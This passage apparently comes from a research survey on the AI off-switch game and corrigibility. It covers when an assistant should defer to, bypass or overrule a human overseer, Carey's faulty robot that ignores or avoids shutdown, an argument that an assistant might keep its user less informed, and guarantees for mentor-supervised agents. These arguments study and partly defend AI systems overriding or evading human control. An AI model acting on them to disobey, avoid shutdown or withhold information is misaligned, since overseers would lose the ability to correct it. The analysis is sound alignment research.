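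The off-switch argument is weaker, for a similar reason, when the robot has other ways to learn about U. In the original game, it can learn about U only from the human's decision. *The Off-Switch Game* acknowledges that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself. In the confident hotel case, an assistant that could learn Alice's preferences from her old messages would get the full 40.5 without risking her mistakes.

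### When a machine should overrule its user

A referee replied to Neth that a machine with good reason to disagree shouldn't always defer. Neth accepts that the assistant is acting rationally given its beliefs. If it is right about how likely Alice is to enjoy the hotel and how often her answers are misleading, Alice should also want it to book. When 2 percent of her answers are misleading, deferring to her would leave her 0.32 worse off on average.

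Neth replies that this defence depends on the machine's prior. Part of the appeal of the off-switch game is that designers don't have to specify human preferences correctly, because an uncertain machine will defer anyway. But giving the machine the right prior over those preferences is presumably just as hard.

The hotel example shows why the prior matters when answers can mislead. Suppose designers give the assistant the confident prior, from −10 to 90, when the right prior for Alice runs from −40 to 60. This mistake does no harm if her answers never mislead, because the assistant defers under either prior. But if 2 percent of them mislead, it books without deferring. Under the right prior, booking is worth only 10, while deferring would have been worth 18 − 26 × 0.02 = 17.48.

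The stakes can be much higher than a hotel bill. Neth borrows another example from Russell, in which a machine has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the machine is confident that the plan is worth it and thinks people's answers might mislead it, it may go ahead without deferring to anyone. Even if such cases are rare, one irreversible mistake could be catastrophic. Neth also sees no good reason to think they would be extremely rare, since people often give misleading signals about what they want.

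Milli and colleagues test what happens when the robot's model of human preferences is wrong. In their simulations, the robot chooses among ten actions, and the human's preferences depend on ten features of each action. If the robot's model leaves out features the human cares about, the robot obeys less than it should, and can do worse than a robot that always obeys. An order that makes sense only because of a missing feature looks like a mistake to the robot. If the model includes irrelevant features, the robot obeys more than it needs to, but still eventually learns to do as well as possible. They therefore recommend erring towards a model that is too complex.

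They also suggest a test in which the robot obeys the first ten orders without question and checks whether its model can explain them. If it can't, the robot keeps obeying. In simulations, this improves the results when features are missing and doesn't worsen them in the long run when none are missing.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that such tests catch only some errors. (Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL, is the general model behind the off-switch game. In it, a machine tries to maximize a human's reward without knowing what that reward is.) Suppose a faulty robot can't distinguish a good action from a bad one, and always performs the bad one when it tries to do either. It predicts the human's orders perfectly, passes the test, and then repeats the bad action indefinitely.

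Carey's main example is a programming error. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on the human's preferences. The two values are equally likely, and the human knows which is correct. There is a 10 percent chance that a sign error in the robot's code makes it count the −50 as +54. A robot with this error values the risky action at 2 or more whatever the human prefers, so nothing she tells it about her preferences can change its choice. There is a 5 percent chance that the robot has the error and the risky action is worth −50, which contributes −2.5 to the expected payoff. Even if everything else goes as well as possible, the expected payoff is about −1.

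Adding an off switch that takes effect after the robot starts the risky action doesn't help. Shutting down yields 0, and the faulty robot expects at least 2 if it continues, so it ignores the command. The robot calculates that L is zero, so any suspicion that the human has made a mistake makes it disobey. The off-switch theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the robot has the right beliefs about the human's preferences.

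If the designers instead hard-code the robot to obey shutdown commands, the human can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it takes the risky one. This is worth 0.9. But a faulty robot will avoid the situation in which the switch works if it can. Rewarding it for accepting shutdown can remove this incentive, but the fix is fragile. If the reward exactly equals the value the robot expects from continuing, it will accept shutdown when avoiding the switch carries a small penalty, and avoid the switch when doing so brings a small benefit.

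Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small, simple module that engineers can verify and that still works if the prior or the reward function is wrong. The robot must also have no incentive to remove the module. Carey thinks designing such a system within this framework is feasible, but Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023) says nobody had yet devised an algorithm that gives a system an incentive to accept corrective instructions across plausible toy examples.

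Carey's argument is compatible with that of Milli and colleagues. Milli and colleagues show that a machine with a good model of a fallible human should sometimes disobey her, but a machine with a bad model would also disobey, believing it had the same reason. Designers who can't tell whether their machine's model is good therefore have a reason to want more obedience than the machine would calculate to be best. Milli and colleagues accept this for now and advise designers to err on the side of obedience.

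### When the human knows less than the machine

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In this version, the human never makes mistakes and wants the same thing as her AI assistant, but each sees only part of the situation.

In their main example, she wants to delete some files. She knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant doesn't. The assistant has some code for the job and knows whether it is legacy or modern code, and she doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it pays 0:

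| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always defers, the human can base her decision only on her version. On version 1.0, the code would lose an average of 1, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it would gain an average of 2, so she approves. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The human and the assistant do better if the assistant runs legacy code without her approval and defers to her only about modern code. When it defers, she still approves on version 2.0 and refuses on version 1.0, so the expected payoff is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Garber and colleagues show that this is the best they can do, so the assistant should sometimes bypass a perfectly rational human.

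The difference between asking and deferring matters here too. Her answer reveals her version, because she approves only on version 2.0. If the assistant could hear her answer and then choose, it would follow the answer for modern code and do the opposite for legacy code. It would then run the code only when that helps, for an expected payoff of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. She could get the same result by making the decision herself if the assistant first told her which kind of code it had.

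Garber and colleagues prove that if the human's observations include everything the assistant's reveal about the situation, the assistant can always defer without loss. If the assistant's observations instead include everything the human's reveal, it never needs to defer. Both results also hold when one player gets the other's observations by being told them. As a counterpart of Good's theorem, they also prove that giving either player more information never lowers the expected payoff if both then play as well as possible together.

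Giving the human more information doesn't always make the assistant defer more, though. In a second version of the game, the operating system may be 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the assistant can tell type A code from type B. All six combinations of operating system and code type are equally likely.

| | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

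If the human can see only the first digit of her version, the assistant does best by always deferring. She approves only on version 2.0, and the expected payoff is 1. If she can see the whole number, she should also approve on version 1.1, where type B code gains more than type A code loses. But deferring to her about type A code then gains only 1 in total across the three versions, down from 3, while running it without her approval gains 2. So the assistant defers only about type B code, and the expected payoff rises to 4/3.

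Reducing what the assistant knows can also make it defer less. The effects of communication are just as hard to predict. Garber and colleagues construct games where adding one message to the set the assistant can send changes its best policy from always deferring to almost never deferring. In other games, it defers less when the human has fewer messages to choose from.

Similar results about information hold even without elaborate coordination between the players, when the human ignores what she could learn from the fact that the assistant has deferred to her. Giving such a human more information can even lower the payoff, so the assistant might have a reason to keep her less informed.

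The best joint policy maximizes the human's payoff by definition, even when it includes bypassing her. Garber and colleagues still see reason to worry about bypassing her, because the payoff in the model may leave out some of what she cares about. They assume that asking her doesn't reduce the payoff and that the game has only one round, and they don't know how often situations like their examples occur in practice.

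### Recent versions of the game

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 change the structure of the game. Garber and colleagues assume that answers carry no penalty, but *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) attaches one to both the AI's request and the human's oversight. Even a small penalty can matter, since one above 0.5 would make the confident hotel assistant book without deferring.

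The game also shows that an AI can request oversight too often. The AI knows which of two situations it is in, and one type of human would want to stop the AI in only one of them. If it requests oversight only in that situation, she can tell from the request which situation it is in. If it asks in both, she can't tell them apart and has to respond the same way, so she either allows a harmful action or blocks a good one.

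In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the AI chooses between acting on its own and requesting oversight, and the original off-switch game is a special case. The AI's incentive to request oversight comes from the rewards it has learned to expect rather than from uncertainty about what the human wants, so Good's theorem doesn't supply the argument for deferring in this version.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) treats the human as a player who knows her own preferences and sends the robot a message. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) uses a similar model in which the robot can block or cause its own shutdown. A safe robot should do neither, and should pursue its objectives effectively as long as nobody shuts it down.

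*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) presents a negative result about agents that simply maximize expected reward given their beliefs. Such an agent gets zero reward after shutdown, while its reward function assigns positive rewards even to states that humans consider catastrophic. As in Carey's example, the agent treats the wrong reward as the right one, so it has no incentive to accept correction.

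## Asking an overseer whose answer is read inexactly

When a human's answers may be misleading, an assistant can do worse by deferring than by acting at once, but Good's theorem still implies that it loses nothing by asking and then choosing for itself. The theorem assumes that the assistant knows which answer it has received. Neth, citing Das, briefly notes that the theorem does not apply if evidence fails to form a partition. Neth lists this among several known limits and advises supporters of the off-switch approach to check whether such limits apply to AI agents.

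Neth doesn't develop the point, and it is easy to overlook. London and Mohseni list several conditions for the theorem, including free information and states that don't depend on acts, but they omit the partition condition. Das's examples are about walls. The example below adapts them to an overseer's approval, using hypothetical payoffs.

### One manager or two

Suppose an AI system looks after a company's files and can either delete an old archive or leave it alone. A manager knows whether anyone still needs the archive, and would approve the deletion only if nobody does. Deleting the archive has a value of 1 if she would approve and −150 if she would refuse. Leaving it alone has a value of 0. The system has a credence of 0.99 that she would approve, so deleting the archive without asking has an expected value of 0.99 − 0.01 × 150 = −0.51. A system that doesn't ask therefore leaves the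 archive alone unless its credence is above 150/151, or about 0.9934.

If the system asks, it always receives a yes, because a fault in the channel turns the manager's no into a yes and leaves her yes unchanged. The value of asking depends on what the system learns from the reply.

The system might learn only that it has received a yes. It would have received one in any case, so its credence stays at 0.99 and it leaves the archive alone. Asking is worth 0, the same as not asking. The reply is an extremely noisy signal, but the system knows what it was, so Good's theorem applies.

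The system might instead take the reply at face value. Its evidence is then that the manager approves, even when she has refused. Its credence rises to 1 whether she approved or refused, so it always deletes the archive, and asking is worth −0.51.

Now suppose the system's evidence is always true. It learns from a genuine yes that the manager approves, but it learns nothing from a corrupted yes and can't tell that it has learned nothing. It deletes the archive if she approves, and otherwise its credence stays at 0.99 and it does nothing. Asking is worth 0.99, as much as if the system could always tell what she had decided.

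True evidence is no longer enough if the deletion needs two approvals. Suppose two departments share the archive, and deleting it is worth 1 if both managers approve and −150 if either refuses. The system has credence 0.005 that only the first manager refuses, and the same credence that only the second does. The system is certain that they won't both refuse, so at most one of the two replies can be corrupted.

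| | Both approve | Only the first approves | Only the second approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence before asking | 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| What the system learns | Both approve | The first approves | The second approves |
| Credence that both approve, after asking | 1 | about 0.995 | about 0.995 |
| Payoff if it asks first | 1 | −150 | −150 |

If only the first manager approves, the system learns this from her reply and nothing from the other manager's. It rules out the world where she refuses, so its credence that both approve rises to 0.99/0.995. This is above 0.9934, and deleting the archive now seems to be worth about 0.24. The same happens if only the second manager approves. The system therefore deletes the archive in every case, and asking is worth −0.51. The example has the same structure as the sandalwood wall, with two managers in place of two senses.

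The chance that someone objects is 1 percent whether there is one manager or two. With one manager, asking is worth 0.99 if the evidence is true. With two, a true report that one manager approves makes the system confident enough to ignore the possibility that the other has refused.

### What a program learns from a message

It's unclear whether any real system has evidence like this. If a program receives only the text of the reply, its input is the same whether a yes is genuine or corrupted, so its credences can't depend on which it is, except by chance. This excludes both cases where the evidence is always true, because in those cases the system has different credences after a genuine yes and a corrupted one.

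The program might still take the text at face value, but its designers can prevent this by making it update on "I have received a yes" instead of "the manager approves". This amounts to conditionalizing on having received the evidence. That rule seemed too hard for the bettor at the unmarked clock to follow, since he would have had to become certain of the hand's exact position, but a program can follow it easily because it has the text of the reply on record.

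Das could reply that two situations that seem alike to an agent may still give it different evidence. For a machine, the inputs would have to differ in a way that affects its credences without its being able to tell how. For example, a recording of a manager's voice and a synthetic copy might differ slightly, and a neural network might respond to the difference without accurately estimating its own response. The worry therefore seems weakest for typed answers and stronger for systems that work out what people want from their speech or behaviour.

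### A switch tied to the approvals

Suppose each manager also has a key, and turns it only if she approves. The system can connect the deletion to a switch that works only if both managers have turned their keys. The switch deletes the archive when both approve and otherwise does nothing, so using it is worth 0.99.

The system can prefer to use the switch without learning anything. Its credence that both managers approve can stay at 0.99, and it can still regard an outright deletion as a bad bet. Its preference for the switch is an instance of Conditionality, Ahmed and Salow's principle that an agent should let its act depend on the true answer to a question when it can do so freely.

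The switch also works if the system receives the managers' replies. If only one manager approves, the system estimates that deleting the archive outright is worth 0.24 and that the switch is worth about 0.995. If both approve, it expects the same payoff either way. It therefore never expects to gain by bypassing the switch.

However, the switch has to respond to the managers' decisions, not to the messages that reach the system. A switch that responded to the messages would delete the archive every time, because every message is a yes, and using such a switch would be worth −0.51. The link helps only if the fault in the channel can't affect the link's input.

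The managers also have to be fairly reliable. Suppose that, because they misjudge the archive or turn their keys by accident, the switch does the wrong thing with probability e, whether or not the deletion would be good. The switch is then worth (1 − e) × 0.99 − e × 1.5 = 0.99 − 2.49e, which is better than doing nothing if e is below about 40 percent. The limit is this high because the system would otherwise leave the archive alone and gain nothing. An assistant already confident enough to act can tolerate far less error, and in the confident hotel case the limit was about 1.2 percent.

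Neth makes a related point about the off-switch game, which does not specify whether the human's answer takes effect automatically. If it does, misleading answers can give a machine a reason not to defer. If it doesn't, the machine might instead refuse to listen because the information has negative value.

The table compares the two arrangements with choosing immediately. In the second column, the machine receives the answer and chooses for itself. In the third, a switch carries out whatever the overseer has actually decided.

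| | Asking, then choosing | Mechanical link |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable overseer, answer read exactly | Never worse | Never worse |
| Misleading answers, read exactly | Never worse, but the machine may ignore the answer | Can be worse, as in the confident hotel case |
| Reliable overseer, answer read inexactly | Can be worse, as with two approvals | Never worse |
| Misleading answers, read inexactly | Can be worse | Can be worse |

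A designer who worries that the answer will be read inexactly therefore has a reason to prefer a mechanical link. If the worry is instead that people give misleading answers, that is a reason to let a machine with a good prior receive the answer and choose.

### Ratings read to within one step

Inexact reading is harmless for one common kind of question. Suppose an overseer rates a plan from 1 to 5, and a system can read the rating only to within one step. If the rating is 3, the system learns only that it is 2, 3 or 4. This is like the unmarked clock, but on a scale with two ends. The possible contents aren't nested, so by Geanakoplos's theorem asking must hurt for some prior and some decision. But asking never hurts when the system is deciding whether to go ahead with the plan, and going ahead is better exactly when the rating reaches a certain threshold.

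For example, suppose going ahead is worth 1 if the rating is at least 4 and −1 if it is lower, while holding back is worth 0.

| True rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence before asking | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Ratings left open after asking | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 3, 4, 5 | 4, 5 |
| Choice after asking | Hold back | Hold back | Go ahead | Go ahead | Go ahead |
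| Payoff | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

Without asking, the system would go ahead, which is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If it asks, it makes a mistake when the rating is 3, because it then gives 4 a higher probability than 2 and 3 together. But it avoids the bad plans rated 1 and 2, so asking is worth 0.4. A switch driven by the true rating would be worth 0.6.

To prove the general result, let t be the threshold. Going ahead gains g if the rating is t or higher and loses l if it is lower, where g and l are positive. If the rating is t + 1 or higher, every rating the system leaves open reaches the threshold, so it correctly goes ahead. If the rating is t − 2 or lower, no rating it leaves open reaches the threshold, so it correctly holds back. It can therefore make mistakes only when the rating is t or t − 1.

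Let a, b, c and d be the system's prior credences in the ratings t − 2, t − 1, t and t + 1, with zero for any rating off the scale. Assume it holds back if the two options seem equally good.

- At t, it goes ahead if g(c + d) is greater than lb.
- At t − 1, it goes ahead if gc is greater than l(a + b).

Whenever the condition for going ahead at t − 1 is met, the condition at t is met too, since c + d is at least c and a + b is at least b. So the system never goes ahead at t − 1 while holding back at t. This would be the equivalent of what happens to the bettor at the clock, who always buys the wrong bet. Three possibilities remain:

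1. The system goes ahead at t and holds back at t − 1. It then makes the right choice at every rating.
2. It goes ahead at both. Its only mistake is at t − 1, where it expects to lose lb. But gc is greater than l(a + b), and so greater than lb, which means that its gain at t outweighs this loss. Asking is therefore better than never going ahead. It is also at least as good as always going ahead, because the system now holds back at ratings below t − 1.
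3. It holds back at both. Its only mistake is at t, where it forgoes gc. But g(c + d) is at most lb, so gc is at most lb, and by holding back at t − 1 it avoids a loss at least as large. Asking is therefore at least as good as always going ahead. It is also at least as good as never going ahead, because the system now goes ahead only at ratings above t.

Asking is therefore at least as good as either option the system could choose without asking, whatever its prior.

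The argument extends to a system that can read the rating only to within two steps, or any other fixed number of steps. When the ratings it can't rule out fall on both sides of the threshold, raising the true rating by one removes a rating below the threshold from that set and adds one above it. So if the system goes ahead at some rating, it also goes ahead at every higher one, and the same comparisons work at the point where it switches. The gains and losses can also vary in size, as long as going ahead is better at every rating from t upwards and worse at every rating below t.

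But asking could hurt when the choice has more than one boundary, as when a system should act only if the rating is neither too high nor too low. The viewer of the wall in three shades of red faced such a choice. Her gamble won only if the wall was the middle shade, and looking cost her $90.

The margin also has to be the same at every rating. Suppose the ratings run from 1 to 3, the system's credences in them are 0.35, 0.25 and 0.4, and going ahead has a value of 1 if the rating is 3 and −1 otherwise. If the system learns nothing when the rating is 3 but can rule out 1 when the rating is 2, it holds back at 3 and goes ahead at 2. If it also holds back at 1, asking has an expected value of −0.25, compared with 0 for holding back without asking.

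The two managers cause trouble because the system learns about each of them separately, so its evidence isn't a range on one scale. Suppose a clerk instead counts the approvals, and the system can read the total only to within one step. Its credence that the total is 2 then stays at 0.99 whether the total is 1 or 2, so it leaves the archive alone and asking is worth 0. The cruder report removes the loss of 0.51. (It also removes any benefit from asking, which the switch would have kept.)

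### Doubts about one's own updating

An agent that knows exactly what it has learned may still be unsure how it will respond. *Rational Aversion to Information* (Neth 2023) argues that this uncertainty can make it rational to refuse free information, even if the information is partitional and the agent maximizes expected utility. Good's proof requires the agent to be certain that it will conditionalize, and even an agent that always conditionalizes might have good reason not to be certain of this in advance.

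In one of Neth's examples, someone will toss a fair coin twice. Ann can bet on the second toss, winning $1 if she is right and losing $2 if she is wrong, or not bet. She can find out the result of the first toss before she decides. If she conditionalizes, the result makes no difference and she doesn't bet. But she thinks there is a probability ε that she will commit the gambler's fallacy and become 0.9 confident that the second toss will differ from the first. She would then make a bet worth −$0.50 by her present credences, so finding out the result is worth −$ε/2.

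The system that looks after the archive could be in the same position. Suppose it knows that it should conclude only that it has received a yes, but thinks that with probability ε it will treat the yes as proof of approval. With one manager, asking is then worth −0.51ε.

Ann's information was useless to her, but useful information can have the same problem. In a second example, the coin has an unknown bias, and Ann thinks the second toss has a 2/3 chance of matching the first. She can make a cautious bet that wins or loses $1, or a bold one that wins $2 or loses $10. If she conditionalizes after seeing the first toss, she makes the cautious bet, which is worth 1/3 of a dollar. If she overreacts to it, she makes the bold bet, which is worth −$2 by her present lights. Seeing the first toss is therefore worth (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε, which is negative if ε is greater than 1/7. (Neth supposes that Ann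 becomes 0.9 confident when she overreacts. At exactly 0.9 the two bets would seem equally good to her, so the example needs a slightly higher figure.)

Neth proves that any probability of failing to conditionalize, however small, makes free information harmful in some decision. Suppose an agent's present credence in A given E is r, but it thinks that after learning E it might have a higher credence, q. It will be offered a bet on A that is called off unless E is true, at odds worth taking only if its credence in A is above some threshold between r and q. The agent will decline if it conditionalizes, but if its credence rises to q, it will accept a bet that it now expects to lose money on. The argument is similar if the mistaken credence is too low.

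The proof assumes that, once the agent has learned E, any departure from conditionalization is unrelated to which option is actually best. Under this assumption, doubts about updating can never raise the value of information. The assumption is needed because a departure might otherwise help. For example, an agent that could foresee the second toss would violate conditionalization and win more often.

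According to Neth, AI agents may malfunction just as people may. Neth adds that exact conditionalization is computationally hard. For Bayesian networks, a standard way to represent probabilities over many variables, it is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. Even approximating it is NP-hard, and with continuous variables there may be no way to compute it at all. A sufficiently advanced AI agent would presumably know this about itself, so it would not be certain that it will conditionalize.

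These results are about the hardest cases. Updating a small model on a yes or a no is simple arithmetic, although working out what the answer implies for a detailed model of someone's preferences may be much harder. Neth's theorem also shows only that asking would hurt in some decision whose stakes fall in a particular range, so it does not follow that a machine should avoid any particular question.

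The range can matter in practice, though. Suppose the confident hotel assistant hears Alice perfectly but thinks there is a probability ε that it will act as if she had given the opposite answer. Asking then has the same value as deferring to someone who gives misleading answers at that rate, so it is worse than booking at once if ε is above about 1.2 percent. The assistant could protect itself from misleading answers by ignoring them, but that doesn't help here because the fault lies in how it will respond. A switch driven by Alice's decision would avoid the problem, since the assistant wouldn't have to update on anything.

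### Guarantees for agents that ask for help

Some recent machine learning research studies when an agent should ask for help from a human or another trusted source, usually called a mentor. A mentor is useful because an agent can't always learn by trial and error. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a choice between two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent with no other information can't find out which is which without risking permanently low reward.

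Their agent can ask the mentor at any step what the mentor would do, and it keeps a record of what the mentor did in earlier situations. At each step, it works out its default action. If it has a record of the mentor taking that action in a sufficiently similar situation, it takes the action. Otherwise it asks, copies the mentor's action, and adds the answer to its record. It sometimes asks in familiar situations too, but it still takes its default action and uses the answer only to improve later defaults. This method relies on the assumption that the mentor's action in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one.

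Plaut and colleagues prove that, over a long enough period, the agent's average reward per step comes close to the mentor's, while the share of steps at which it asks falls towards zero. They also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn. The agent can still ask many questions. If one number describes a situation, their bound on the number of questions over T steps grows in proportion to T to the power 3/4. If it takes ten numbers, the exponent is 21/22, so the share of steps at which the agent asks may fall very slowly.

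The mentor doesn't have to be good, because the guarantee only compares the agent with the mentor. But the guarantee assumes that the agent observes the mentor's action without error whenever it asks. If the agent misread an answer in an unfamiliar situation, it would immediately take the wrong action, and it might repeat the mistake in similar situations because the wrong answer would be in its record. If the misreading were consistent, one might treat the mentor and the faulty channel together as a single, worse mentor. The agent would then be guaranteed only to do about as well as the answers it receives, which isn't reassuring if the channel turns refusals into approvals.

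In unfamiliar situations, this agent copies the overseer's answer whatever it is, so it defers in the off-switch game's sense. Its guarantee therefore doesn't come from Good's theorem. An inexact reading is still a problem, because in those situations the agent carries out the answer it reads, which may not be the one the overseer gave.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an arrangement closer to the mechanical link. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows for a very bad reward of −L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent believes it could lose a lot by trying something new and gain only a little. Suppose L is 100 and the agent now expects a reward of 0.9. A new plan that might raise this to 1 is worth trying only if the agent thinks the chance of getting −100 instead is below about 0.1 percent.

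If the agent's expected reward falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes control for that step. Mentors also take control at random for short periods, so the agent can learn from what they do. The probability that such a period begins is 10 percent at step 1,000 and 1 percent at step 1,000,000. Whenever a mentor has control, the mentor's action takes effect directly, so the agent doesn't have to interpret an answer first.

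Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor at almost every step. They also prove that the agent's own reward-maximizing policy won't cause an event that has never happened before a mentor does, provided that a short computer program could detect the event. These guarantees make the agent safe only if its mentors are safe.

Inexact reading could still affect when the mentors take control. In the model, the agent calculates its expected reward from a complete and exact record of its past actions, observations and rewards. The observations can be noisy, but the agent must know what they were. It must also update on them perfectly, using an idealized method that no computer can carry out in full. An agent that misread its history might not notice that it was in an unfamiliar situation, and so never hand over control.
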